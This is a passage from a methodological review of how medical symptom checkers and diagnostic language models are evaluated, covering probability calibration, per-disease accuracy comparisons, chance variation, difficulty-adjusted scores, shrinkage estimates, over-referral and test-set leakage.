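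Finally, the mean depends on which diseases the tool considers. Suppose a tool weights pulmonary embolism at 30, pneumonia at 20 and pleurisy at 10, then scales these weights to add up to 100%. Pulmonary embolism gets 50%. If the tool also considers a strained muscle, with a weight of 40, pulmonary embolism falls to 30%, although nothing about the patient has changed. Without a "none of these" option, a tool must also divide the full 100% among the listed diseases, however poorly they fit. The tool that gave 70%, 20% and 10% to a cold, flu and COVID-19 left no probability for pneumonia.

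The measure is safer for following one model through the same cases with a fixed list of diseases. In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) compared a language model that chose its own questions with one that received the most useful facts, selected by a model that had seen the complete case. After three steps, the mean probability of the reference diagnosis had risen by 8 percentage points with the model's own questions and by 30 with the selected facts. The probabilities changed almost as much overall with the model's own questions as with the selected facts (0.53 against 0.63 on a measure of how far two distributions differ), but much of that change was not towards the right disease.

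### Ada's probabilities in two trials

*Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* (Knitza, Tascilar and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 102 medical students in Germany. Each student read three vignettes, about granulomatosis with polyangiitis (an inflammation of small blood vessels), rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, with all examination and laboratory findings removed. Half of the students could use Ada, and everyone listed up to five diagnoses. Using Ada added about seven minutes per case and did not significantly improve accuracy, which varied greatly between the three diseases.

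The researchers also recorded the probabilities that Ada gave each of the 51 students who used it. For each vignette and each position on the list, they compared the mean probability of correct suggestions with that of incorrect ones. The correct suggestions had a clearly higher mean only for the first position in the first vignette, and in many of the other comparisons the incorrect ones had the higher mean. Students sometimes followed Ada's incorrect suggestions. In the first vignette, five of the nine students for whom Ada put pneumonia first did the same, while nobody in the group without Ada did.

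This result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because there were only three patients. Fibromyalgia, which Ada ranked first for 16 students on the lupus vignette, is much more common than lupus. A calibrated tool given only a history of fatigue and aching joints might assign fibromyalgia the higher probability, and would be wrong on this vignette every time. Testing calibration requires many different cases, in roughly the proportions found among users. Ada has also changed since the trial, which used a dozen versions of the app.

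The later emergency department trial by Knitza and colleagues had 437 different patients. Ada's mean probability for its first suggestion was 51% when the suggestion was identical to the discharge diagnosis, 42% when it was plausible and 40% when it was different. Symptoma's figures were 75%, 81% and 79%, so its probabilities did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

Weighted by number of patients, these figures average about 42% for Ada and 80% for Symptoma. Ada's first suggestion was right in 14% of patients under the strict match rule and 58% under the lenient one, so Ada was overconfident by the strict rule and underconfident by the lenient one. Symptoma's was right in 4% and 38%, respectively, so it was overconfident under both rules.

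### From examination questions to case vignettes

Newer models are much better calibrated on some tests, but good calibration on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, gave the same models 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training examinations and 70 diagnostic vignettes, mostly published reports of rare diseases. Each examination question had four or five options. Each vignette had 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the reference diagnosis in 52 of the 70 vignettes.

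Jev, Clef and Microsoft-Decision-1 return a probability for each option directly, as does GPT-6 Luna through the interface used in the study. GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, gave its probabilities as text when prompted. The table gives results for the English version of the examination questions and for the 52 vignettes.

| Model | Exam: correct | Exam: mean probability | Exam: ECE | Vignettes: correct | Vignettes: mean probability | Vignettes: ECE |
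|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.9% | 91.9% | 0.010 | 50.0% | 65.9% | 0.174 |
| Clef | 93.0% | 91.3% | 0.034 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 0.066 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0% | 93.4% | 0.073 | 40.4% | 73.0% | 0.331 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7% | 91.4% | 0.062 | 63.5% | 70.3% | 0.113 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.014 | 76.9% | 81.4% | 0.074 |

Jev was almost perfectly calibrated on the examination questions and clearly overconfident on the vignettes. Its confidence was 26 points lower on the vignettes, which were harder, but its accuracy was 42 points lower. GPT-6 Luna went from underconfident on the examination questions to overconfident on the vignettes.

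The change matters to anyone who uses a cut-off, such as a clinic that accepts every answer with a probability of at least 90% and has a doctor check the rest. With that cut-off, 98.5% of Jev's accepted answers were right on the English examination questions, compared with 11 of 13 (85%) on the vignettes. GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities were more reliable on the vignettes, where all 23 of its accepted answers were correct.

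With only 52 vignettes, the smaller errors in the table could be due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance if it spread its answers evenly over the five bins above 50%. Clef and GPT-6 Sol are below that, while Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 are well above it. Microsoft-Decision-1 still gave the correct answer a higher probability in 81% of possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, compared with 74% for Jev. With enough solved cases of the same kind, Microsoft-Decision-1's developers could therefore improve its probabilities a great deal by scaling them down.

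The other 18 vignettes had no correct option, because the options were diagnoses suggested by AI systems in an earlier study, and none of those systems had suggested the right disease. Six of the nine model set-ups, when forced to choose, still gave at least one wrong answer a probability of 90% or more. Madrid-García and colleagues then added "None of the above" to every case. GPT-6 Sol never chose it for any of the 18, and GPT-6 Luna chose it for four. A small model called Laya chose it for nine, but also for 32 of the 52 cases that did have a correct option.

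### A calibration error from ten cases

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a decision-support system for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs a small language model offline on a laptop. The system ranked the correct disease first in eight of ten test cases, with an expected calibration error of 0.275. The researchers consider this error too high for users to treat the probabilities as more than a relative ranking. The interface therefore shows the diseases in order, each with a bar and a severity label, and suggests a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered test results.

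Ten cases are too few to show that Aletheia is poorly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated tool tested on ten cases, two in each of the five bins above 50%, would have an average ECE of 0.23, because two cases can give an accuracy of only 0%, 50% or 100%. Aletheia's ECE of 0.275 is only slightly higher. The test cases also came from the same templates as much of the training data, so Aletheia's probabilities could be worse on real patients.

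The cautious display is still sensible, since there is no evidence that the probabilities are reliable. But the bars' lengths are proportional to the probabilities, so a clinician who sees one bar three times as long as another may well conclude that its disease is three times as likely. A plain numbered list would avoid this.

### How the question changes the probability

A language model has no single stored probability for a diagnosis, so researchers have to obtain one. They can ask the model for a percentage, calculate how likely it was to write each disease's name, or repeat the question and count how often it gives the same answer.

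These methods measure different things. The probability that a model's next word will be "pneumonia" depends on how it tends to phrase things as well as on the patient, and *ViSTA* warns that a model's bias toward certain answers can produce extreme values. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* makes the distinction in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Repeating the question has a different weakness, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

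Sharma and colleagues compared ways of estimating a language model's confidence in a diagnosis, using published case reports with seven possible diagnoses and models much smaller than today's leading ones. They measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Word probabilities scored 0.760 and agreement between repeated answers scored 0.584. Their own method scored 0.923. It has the model invent descriptions of each disease and gives more probability to the diseases whose descriptions most resemble the real case. It also lets a clinician enter a prior.

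*Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tested six ways of asking a model to classify images of bowel tissue. Some asked for a probability for each of nine tissue types, and others asked for a ranked top three. Even the model's accuracy depended on the format.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether language models report settled probability estimates, using four diagnostic tasks that covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked each model for the probability of a condition, then asked again after telling it that its answer would be scored by squared error. A model that reported a settled estimate would give the same answer both times. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the difference was about as large as the ordinary variation between answers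 when the original question was repeated. For Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, the difference was much larger.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate conversation, to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 15% for Llama, so the probabilities left out some of the information about the patient that the decisions reflected. The models' probabilities were also inconsistent with one another. For example, if half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40% chance of heart disease and non-smokers 20%, it should give 30% to a patient from that group whose smoking status isn't provided. The models' probabilities usually departed from this rule by more than those of a simple statistical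 model fitted to the data.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily improve calibration. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, revealed 1,050 case reports to language models one finding at a time and let them decide when to name a diagnosis. They calculated the probability of each of ten candidate diseases from the model's word probabilities. Switching on the reasoning mode raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of all seven models they tested it on. The main reason was probably that, in at least 94% of cases, the reasoning models named a disease before there was enough evidence.

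The size of the increase is uncertain. For Qwen3.8-27B, the reported ECE rose from 0.31 to 0.74, but the mean probability of the known diagnosis was 41% with reasoning on. An ECE can't exceed 1 minus that mean, or 0.59, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of answers.

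## Comparing one disease with the average across many

Accuracy figures usually cover a whole test set, but a rheumatology clinic wants to know how a tool does on lupus. A claim such as "the tool does worse on lupus than on average" compares two accuracy figures, which should come from the same version of the tool, the same kind of input and the same match rule. The lupus cases should also be about as hard as the others, and there should be enough of them to rule out luck.

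Published results for Ada meet hardly any of the conditions for concluding that it is unusually good at diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis and poor at diagnosing lupus and granulomatosis with polyangiitis, although its scores make it seem so. In the 400-vignette test in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, Ada had the right disease among its first five suggestions in about 76% of cases. In the trial with medical students by Knitza and colleagues, it did so in 98% of attempts at a vignette about rheumatoid arthritis, 51% for lupus and 43% for granulomatosis with polyangiitis.

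### Micro and macro averages

"Average" can mean two things. The micro average is the mean over all cases, so a disease with many cases counts for more. The macro average is the mean over diseases, with each disease counted once:

micro average = correct cases / all cases

macro average = sum of the diseases' accuracies / number of diseases

Suppose a test set has 900 cases of one common disease and 10 cases of each of ten rare diseases. A tool gets 90% right on the common disease and 20% right on each rare one. The micro average is (810 + 20) / 1,000, or 83%, and the macro average is (90% + 10 × 20%) / 11, or about 26%. If the tool instead got 40% right on one of the rare diseases, the micro average would still be about 83% and the macro average would rise to about 28%. A report could then truthfully describe the tool's result on that disease as 43 points below average or 12 points above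 it, depending on which average it used.

The average across all diseases includes the disease being compared with it, which shrinks the difference between them. The common disease supplies nine-tenths of the cases, so it is only 7 points above the micro average, although it is 70 points above the other ten diseases. Comparing a disease with the average of the others avoids this problem.

The micro average depends on the case mix, meaning which diseases are in the test set and in what proportions. With 100 cases of the common disease instead of 900, the micro average would fall to 55%, even though the tool had not changed. To estimate how often the tool would be right for users, researchers can weight its accuracy on each disease by that disease's share of real complaints. If 99% of users had the common disease, the tool would be right for about 89% of them.

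When every disease has the same number of cases, the average over all cases equals the average of the per-disease scores. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, balanced their test this way, giving 71 language models 100 exam questions from each of 11 medical topics. A balanced average can still hide a weakness. Kimi K2 ranked 12th overall and beat the top model, GPT-5, by nearly one standard deviation on communication skills, but it did poorly on the lungs and kidneys. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle patients' descriptions of their symptoms.

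### Differences that arise by chance

If a tool gets 4 of 10 cases of a disease right, the exact 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 12% to 74%. Wilson's method gives a slightly narrower interval, 17% to 69%. The tool could therefore be nearly useless for that disease or good at it.

The problem grows when a study covers many diseases, because the tool will do badly on some by chance. Suppose a tool has a true accuracy of 60% on every one of 200 diseases, and researchers test it on 10 cases of each. It will score 30% or less on about 11 diseases and 90% or more on about nine. A paper could list the worst 11 as the tool's weaknesses and suggest reasons for each. On 10 new cases of each, the tool would average about 60% on those 11 diseases.

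Real test sets often have few cases of each disease. The 400 vignettes in the Avey study covered 266 diseases, or about 1.5 cases per disease, so the measured accuracy for most diseases could only be 0% or 100%. If average accuracy is 60% and the true accuracy for one disease is 40%, a study needs about 47 cases of that disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true accuracy is 50%, the study needs about 190 cases.

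Writing more vignettes only partly solves the problem. According to *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, there is no agreed number, and symptom checker studies have used anywhere from 3 to 400. The paper used only 24 for each condition because typical presentations of a single condition eventually start to repeat. A near-copy of an earlier vignette adds little information, so a precise estimate of accuracy on one disease requires many different patients. Even 24 distinct cases leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

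### Ada on three rheumatic diseases

In the student trial, Ada's 98% for rheumatoid arthritis (95% interval 90% to 100%) comes from 51 attempts that all used the same written patient. The interval measures how consistently different students got Ada to suggest rheumatoid arthritis for that patient, not how often Ada would recognise the disease in different patients.

The table gives Ada's scores with those of the students who worked without it.

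| Vignette | Ada, first suggestion | Ada, any of five | Students alone, first diagnosis | Students alone, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 51% | 98% | 87% | 94% |
| Lupus | 4% | 51% | 35% | 59% |
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 29% | 43% | 37% | 40% |

Ada's weakest disease depends on the cut-off. It was granulomatosis with polyangiitis when all five suggestions counted, and lupus when only the first did.

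With up to five suggested diagnoses counted, the students' scores are in the same order as Ada's and within 8 points of them. Most of the gap between 98% and 43% therefore probably reflects how hard each vignette was. With only the first diagnosis counted, Ada was 36 points behind the students on rheumatoid arthritis, its best disease by raw score, but only 8 points behind on granulomatosis with polyangiitis. List length explains some of the difference between the five-diagnosis and first-diagnosis comparisons, since Ada averaged about four suggestions per case and the students working alone about two.

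Accuracy also depends on which answers count as correct. In 19 of the 51 attempts at rheumatoid arthritis, Ada's first suggestion was Felty syndrome, a rare complication of that disease, which counted as wrong in the trial. Accepting it would raise Ada's first-place accuracy from 51% to 88%. No similar near miss is reported for lupus, where Ada's usual wrong answer was fibromyalgia, an unrelated condition.

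The students' input also differed between the two diseases. The vignette about granulomatosis with polyangiitis included ear infections, sinusitis and coughing up blood, all useful clues to the disease. None of the 34 students whose entries the researchers could retrieve entered any of the three into Ada. For rheumatoid arthritis, all 34 entered morning stiffness, a typical symptom. The trial found no significant link between the share of symptoms a student entered and how high Ada ranked the right disease, but it couldn't test the effect of clues that nobody entered.

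Ada's many software updates during the trial are less of a concern when comparing the three diseases, since every student worked through all three vignettes. They matter more when comparing the results with the 76% average, which comes from a test about two years later in which physicians entered the cases.

In a reply to a published comment, Knitza and Hueber (2022) explained that they chose vignettes with very typical symptoms to create a "best-case scenario". They also concluded that such tools still lack accuracy in certain rare rheumatic diseases. They may well be right, but one vignette per disease is not enough to show whether a tool is weak on that disease or the vignette was difficult.

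### WebMD in eight studies

Wallace and colleagues reported that WebMD's first-place accuracy ranged from 3% to 53%. This range can look like a measure of how much accuracy depends on the disease, because several of the eight studies covered a single group of diseases.

| Cases | Number | WebMD's first-place accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency records of people with hepatitis C, HIV or both | 168 | 3%, 7.8% and 7.1% |
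| Patients with inflammatory arthritis | 34 | 19% |
| Primary-care vignettes | 200 | 21% |
| Vignettes about eye conditions | 42 | 26% |
| Vignettes about pain in the face and mouth | 27 | 31% |
| Patients at a hand clinic | 86 | 33% |
| Harvard vignettes | 45 | 36% |
| Australian vignettes | 48 | 53% |

The figure for the hand clinic doesn't belong in the list because, elsewhere in the review, it is the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was among the top three. The reference diagnosis for the emergency records was the emergency physician's conclusion, which may often have been something other than hepatitis C. The 3% is therefore weak evidence of how well WebMD recognises the infection.

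The three lowest rows that concern patients' own illnesses or records also used different input from the vignettes, so the effect of the disease can't be separated from the effect of using real patients. Results also vary widely between general test sets. Two studies from 2020, both with a broad mix of conditions, gave 21% and 53%. The Australian vignettes included adapted versions of 30 from the Harvard set, on which WebMD had scored 36% five years earlier. Given the 32-point gap between the two 2020 studies, there is little reason to be confident that the 19% for arthritis is due to the disease.

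### A back pain tool and a general average

Sometimes the result for one disease and the average across many come from different tools. In *A clinical decision support system in back pain* (2021), Benditz, Pulido and colleagues tested a questionnaire app on 86 patients at an orthopaedic clinic in Germany. The app's diagnosis agreed with the spinal surgeon's in 67.4% of cases. The paper compares this with the 34% that Semigran and colleagues found for general symptom checkers in 2015, and calls the app's agreement "really strong" relative to other studies.

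The back pain app chose from about 15 diagnoses, which the patient first narrowed down by marking where the pain was, while the general checkers had to consider the whole of medicine. An app that answered "herniated disc" for every patient would have matched the surgeons' diagnoses in 15 of 86 cases, or 17%. Giving the same answer to 45 vignettes, each about a different disease, would score about 2%.

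The reference diagnoses also favoured the back pain app. Its developers built the algorithm to follow the way spinal surgeons think, and two spinal surgeons from the same clinic supplied the diagnoses. Most of the patients had already had some treatment. The figures of 67.4% and 34% therefore don't measure the same thing, though this doesn't mean the app was poor. The group's earlier version, which agreed with the doctors in 49.6% of cases, is a closer comparison, though the patients were different.

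Part of the agreement also depended on the match rule. When Benditz and colleagues treated facet joint arthritis, low back pain and sacroiliac joint block as one diagnosis, because the initial treatment is nearly the same, agreement rose to 77.9%. (The paper's breakdown by diagnosis contains only 51 exact matches, or 59%, rather than the 58 that 67.4% implies.)

That breakdown allows a better comparison between diseases, since the app, the clinic and the match rule were the same throughout. The app agreed with the surgeons on all 13 sacroiliac joint blocks and all 10 thoracic blocks, but on only 8 of 15 herniated discs and 3 of 10 cases of facet joint arthritis. It missed all six cases of spondylolisthesis, a slipped vertebra, although it could give that diagnosis. Even with so few cases, the difference between 13 out of 13 (exact 95% confidence interval 75% to 100%) and 0 out of 6 (0% to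 46%) is too large to be due to chance.

### The difficulty of the cases

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) compared language models' diagnoses of two diseases under matched conditions. They used 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Four models diagnosed every case, first from the medical history and then with examination and test results.

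Accuracy on COPD was between 82% and 93% at every stage. On relapsing polychondritis, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% with the history alone to 71% with all the test results, and Doubao 1.5's rose from 36% to 79%. The gap between the diseases was about 50 percentage points with the history alone and much smaller with the test results. The four models were about equally good at ranking COPD but differed significantly on relapsing polychondritis, so comparing them on the common disease alone would not have shown the difference.

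With 28 cases of each, these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The study is weaker evidence about rare diseases in general, because it included only one, relapsing polychondritis. That disease affects several organs at once, and a rare disease with a single striking symptom might have been easy to diagnose.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, found a similar pattern across 15 studies. Systems ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52.0% of cases on RareBench and in 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the source of the cases used by Reese and colleagues. Ultra-rare diseases, defined here as those affecting fewer than one person in a million, made up 29.3% of the diseases in RareBench and 52.8% in the Phenopacket Store. The 30-point gap between the two datasets was larger than the gap between plain language models (35.4%)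 and those with search tools or extra training (52.5%).

Some of the 30-point difference comes from which systems were tested, since the RareBench results include several with added tools and the Phenopacket Store results include none. Among plain models, the best results were 32% to 46% on RareBench and 20% to 24% on the Phenopacket Store. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference either, because plain models scored only 16% to 20% on another test set with almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench. Nguyen and colleagues could also classify only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases by rarity.

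Results from a single system, DeepRare, show the effect of case mix more clearly. Its first-place accuracy ranged from 29% to 73% across seven test sets. The highest accuracy came from a set of 624 cases covering only 74 diseases, so a few familiar diseases could contribute many correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues ask future studies to report accuracy separately by how common the diseases are.

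### The Capability Comparison Score

One way to measure how hard a case is is by its item difficulty, the share of the tools attempting the case that get it right. Despite the name, a high value means an easy case. If 12 tools attempt a vignette and 9 get it right, its item difficulty is 0.75.

The research group of Kopka and Feufel used this to develop the Capability Comparison Score (CCS), for tests in which some tools can't process every case. A tool earns more for solving a hard case than an easy one, and loses more for missing an easy case than a hard one. *symptomcheckR*, an article about free software that calculates the score, gives the formula:

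CCS = 100 × (*S* / *n* + 1) / 2

Here *n* is the number of cases the tool attempted. *S* is the sum of (1 − item difficulty) over the cases it solved, minus the sum of item difficulty over the cases it missed. (The article's key has the codes for correct and incorrect answers the wrong way round, which would reward errors.) The formula simplifies to:

CCS = 50 + 50 × (accuracy − mean item difficulty)

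A tool that does exactly as well as the average tool on the cases it attempted scores 50. If two tools each get 60% right, one that attempted easy cases, with a mean item difficulty of 0.70, scores 45, while one that attempted hard cases, with a mean of 0.40, scores 60.

The group applied the score to triage results from the 2015 audit and from the Australian study by Hill and colleagues. Ten of the 15 checkers in the audit changed rank, as did 9 of the 16 in the Australian study. Most of the changes were in the middle of the table. Symptomate had ranked fifth in the audit with 64% accuracy, but it had given triage advice on only 14 cases, which were easy, with a mean item difficulty of 0.69. This gives it a CCS of about 47.5, and it fell to 11th.

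The CCS corrects for which cases a tool skipped. If every tool attempts every case, the mean item difficulty in the simplified formula is the same for all of them, and the CCS ranks them exactly as plain accuracy does. The score also depends on which tools are in the study. Adding five weak tools would make every case look harder and raise the other tools' scores, so a CCS of 55 in one study can't be compared with a CCS of 55 in another.

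Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates difficulty from ability more thoroughly. In the version that Luo and colleagues used, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Luo and colleagues estimated all three from the models' answers, after discarding 455 of the 1,100 questions because they didn't fit well with the others in their topic. The resulting rankings agreed slightly better with outside rankings than rankings by plain accuracy did (an average rank correlation of 0.56 against 0.54), but no single comparison was statistically significant. The method also needs many test-takers, and most studies of symptom checkers have had fewer than 25.

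### From triage to diagnosis

The CCS was built for triage. The *symptomcheckR* package covers only triage, on the grounds that a health professional always makes the final diagnosis. Kopka and Feufel note that evaluating diagnosis would require a procedure for deciding what counts as a match, and other measures, such as scores that take in the whole list of suggested diagnoses. The CCS formula works with any result that is either right or wrong, including top-k accuracy, but the score means something different when applied to diagnosis.

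The difficulty of a diagnosis item depends on the match rule and k. The rheumatoid arthritis vignette would be fairly hard for Ada under the trial's rule with k = 1, but easy if Felty syndrome counted as a match or if k were 5. Triage has only three or four possible answers, so scoring choices can change its difficulty less.

Item difficulty also depends on how many tools cover the disease. If only three of ten tools cover a disease, and all three identify it correctly, the item difficulty is 0.3. This suggests a hard case, although every tool that covers the disease identified it.

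Cases that no tool solves are also more common in diagnosis. Each such case adds nothing to *S* but still counts in *n*, so it moves every tool's score towards 50. Kopka and Feufel allow researchers to remove these cases, but advise keeping those that are clinically plausible and that physicians can solve, because removing them would inflate the tools' accuracy. Their suggested minimum of 45 vignettes gives about 15 for each of three triage levels, but might give only one per disease.

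With these cautions, the idea behind the score can help with the original question. Suppose a tool correctly diagnoses 50% of lupus cases and 70% of cases of other diseases, while all the tools in the study average 30% and 65%. The tool is less accurate on lupus than on other diseases, but it is 20 points above average on lupus and only 5 points above on the rest. The 20-point lead is more relevant to a clinic choosing between tools for lupus patients, while the 50% accuracy is more relevant to a patient who might have lupus.

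A disease that most software misses may be one that people recognise quite easily, so a study should state whether it has measured difficulty for software or for people. Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, gave the 45 Harvard vignettes to 91 American adults without medical training and compared their answers with those of the 15 checkers that had offered triage advice in 2015. Within each level of urgency, the cases that were hard for the checkers were hardly any harder for the participants than the rest.

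### Sounder comparisons

The simplest improvement is to give the same cases to several tools and to clinicians, and compare the gaps between their scores on the disease and their overall scores. If a tool scores 50% on lupus and 70% overall, and clinicians with the same information score 45% and 70%, lupus is hard for everyone and the tool has no special weakness. If the clinicians score 70% on lupus too, the tool probably has a specific weakness there. Including clinicians also helps with gaps in the tools' knowledge, since clinicians can in principle name any disease.

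Tools often skip cases, so the comparison should use only the cases that both sides attempted. Schmieding and colleagues, for each symptom checker, calculated the participants' accuracy on just the vignettes that the checker had processed. Researchers should still report the skipped cases.

Where clinicians' scores are available, researchers can also match diseases by difficulty, comparing the tool's accuracy on lupus with its accuracy on diseases that clinicians diagnose correctly about as often from symptoms alone. This is more informative than comparing lupus with an average that includes colds and sprained ankles. Researchers could try this with the Avey study's public vignettes and session records, though they would have to group related diseases to get enough cases.

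For small samples, a multilevel model is a better guide than the raw score of each disease. It treats the diseases as related and pulls each one's score towards the overall average, more strongly when there are few cases. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used a similar method, called empirical Bayes, for language models' accuracy on different topics:

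estimate = *w* × own accuracy + (1 − *w*) × expected accuracy

*w* = *A* / (*A* + *σ*²)

*σ*² is the variance in the disease's score that chance alone would produce, and *A* is the variance between the diseases' true accuracies. Suppose the overall accuracy is 60% and true accuracies typically differ from it by about 10 points, so *A* is 0.01. If the aid gets 4 of 10 cases of a disease right, *σ*² is 0.024, so *w* is 0.29 and the estimate is 54%. If it gets 40 of 100 right, *w* is 0.81 and the estimate is 44%.

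Researchers estimate *A* by subtracting the variation expected by chance from the variation they observe. In the example of 200 diseases that all have a true accuracy of 60%, *A* comes out close to zero, so the model gives nearly every disease an estimate of about 60%, including the 11 that scored 30% or less.

Fogliato and colleagues predicted each topic's expected accuracy from features such as the model's stated confidence, instead of using the overall average. They drew small samples from large sets of questions, some medical, and compared their estimates with the accuracy on the full sets. The estimates had on average 30% lower squared error than the raw scores. For topics with many questions, the raw scores were about as accurate.

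Statisticians use the same approach for subgroups of patients in drug trials, and regulators' guidance includes it, according to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026). It can mislead when one group really is different. In simulations for *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), intervals from one such method contained the true effect as little as 78% of the time for some subgroups that differed from the rest. For a diagnostic aid, the adjustment could make a dangerous weakness on one disease look close to average. Papers should therefore publish the raw counts for each disease next to the adjusted estimates.

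An overall average is also more useful with a measure of how much accuracy varies between diseases. The raw spread of scores exaggerates this variation because it includes chance differences. With 10 cases per disease, scores would have a standard deviation of about 15 points even if true accuracy were 60% for every disease. If a study of that size averages 60% and finds a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation of true accuracy is closer to 13. Reporting "60% on average, with most diseases between 47% and 73%" would give a clinic a much better idea of what to expect for lupus than 60% alone.

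## What a good score leaves untested

The measures described so far show how well a tool's answers agree with known diagnoses. A good score supports the conclusion that the tool is safe and useful for people with symptoms only if the test cases resemble real users' complaints and are new to the tool, users can get the same answers from it as in the test, and following those answers leaves them better off.

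### Emergencies among people at home

Serious illness is much rarer among people wondering about a symptom at home than in a set of vignettes. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues calculated how large a study of such people would have to be, even if it scored only triage and sorted complaints into just four groups:

- complaints that pass on their own, such as a bout of vomiting
- mild diseases with a specific treatment, such as a urinary tract infection
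- serious diseases that develop more slowly, such as cancer or rheumatoid arthritis
- life-threatening emergencies, such as a heart attack or an ectopic pregnancy

The sample-size calculation is based on the assumption that the tool classifies 90% of each group correctly. Measuring that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence in all four estimates at once, takes 310 episodes per group. If 0.5% of episodes are life-threatening, researchers must collect 62,000 episodes (310 / 0.005) to find enough emergencies.

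The 0.5% is an assumption, and the total depends heavily on it. The study would need 31,000 episodes at 1% and 310,000 at 0.1%. A study of diagnosis would have to be larger. If ectopic pregnancies made up a twentieth of the emergencies, for example, finding 310 of them would take more than a million episodes.

The two general-population studies in their survey had 3,812 and 4,456 participants, but each checked the diagnosis or the need for care in fewer than 200. If 0.5% of episodes were emergencies, 200 episodes would include one, and a tool that missed it would lose about half a percentage point of accuracy.

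Vignette writers can include as many emergencies as they like, so accuracy on emergencies is easy to measure, but the written cases may not closely resemble real ones. One recent project tried to keep the real proportions. It drew 50,000 cases at random from 3.2 million requests to Germany's medical on-call service and used a language model to turn them into about 48,400 vignettes (Kopka, 2026, *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen*, conference slides). The resulting paper, *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, acknowledges that these still represent only people who contacted the service. The service recorded symptoms from fixed lists, and some online users may have been trying out the system or exaggerating.

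### When a tool sends almost everyone to a doctor

Two studies found that symptom checkers advised users to see a professional in 85% and 86% of episodes. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues point out that this caution limits specificity, whatever an accuracy study might find. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users need professional care, and the tool sends 90% of them, or 180, to a professional. If it sends 850 people in all, the other 670 did not need to go. Only 130 of the 800 people who could have looked after themselves get that advice, for a specificity of 16%. In general:

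specificity = 1 − (share sent − prevalence × sensitivity) / (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence here is the share of users who need professional care. The advice in this example carries almost no information. The tool sends 90% of the people who need care to a doctor, along with 84% of those who don't, so its positive likelihood ratio is 1.07. Advice to see a doctor raises a user's probability of needing care from 20% to 21%. Advice to stay at home is more useful because it lowers the probability to 13%, but only 15% of users get that advice.

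The 20% is also an assumption, and people who open a symptom checker may need care more often than that. If half of them do, and the tool catches every one, specificity is still only 30%. (For a sensitivity of 95%, the paper gives 21.5%, but the formula gives 25%.) The limit applies to tools that send 85% of users to a professional. A chatbot that gives less cautious advice could have a higher specificity, but it might miss more people who need care.

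### Cases the tool has seen before

Language models may have trained on published vignettes, which can raise their scores substantially. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new cases and has memorised the answers to 20 of the 45 vignettes in a test. It would get those 20 right and about 17.5 of the other 25, for a score of 83%. Adding more vignettes from the same public sources would not correct the error.

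*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon test of health assistants, cites the risk of test cases leaking into training data as a weakness of public question sets. Its method generates new patient scenarios on demand. The paper doesn't estimate how much leakage inflates scores, which is hard for outsiders to do because developers of leading models rarely publish their training data. Researchers often compare scores on old and new cases instead.

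The available vignette comparisons give mixed evidence on whether leakage inflates scores. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, language models would have done somewhat worse on the newer Reddit posts than on the 2015 vignettes if each level of urgency had counted equally. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could harder cases. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on ten new scenarios, written so that no model could have trained on them. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts, so a model can score very highly on common diseases with typical symptoms without having seen the case.

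Test cases that researchers release may end up in the training data of later models, so scores on them become harder to interpret with each new generation. Keeping the cases secret would avoid this, but it would also prevent others from checking the results.

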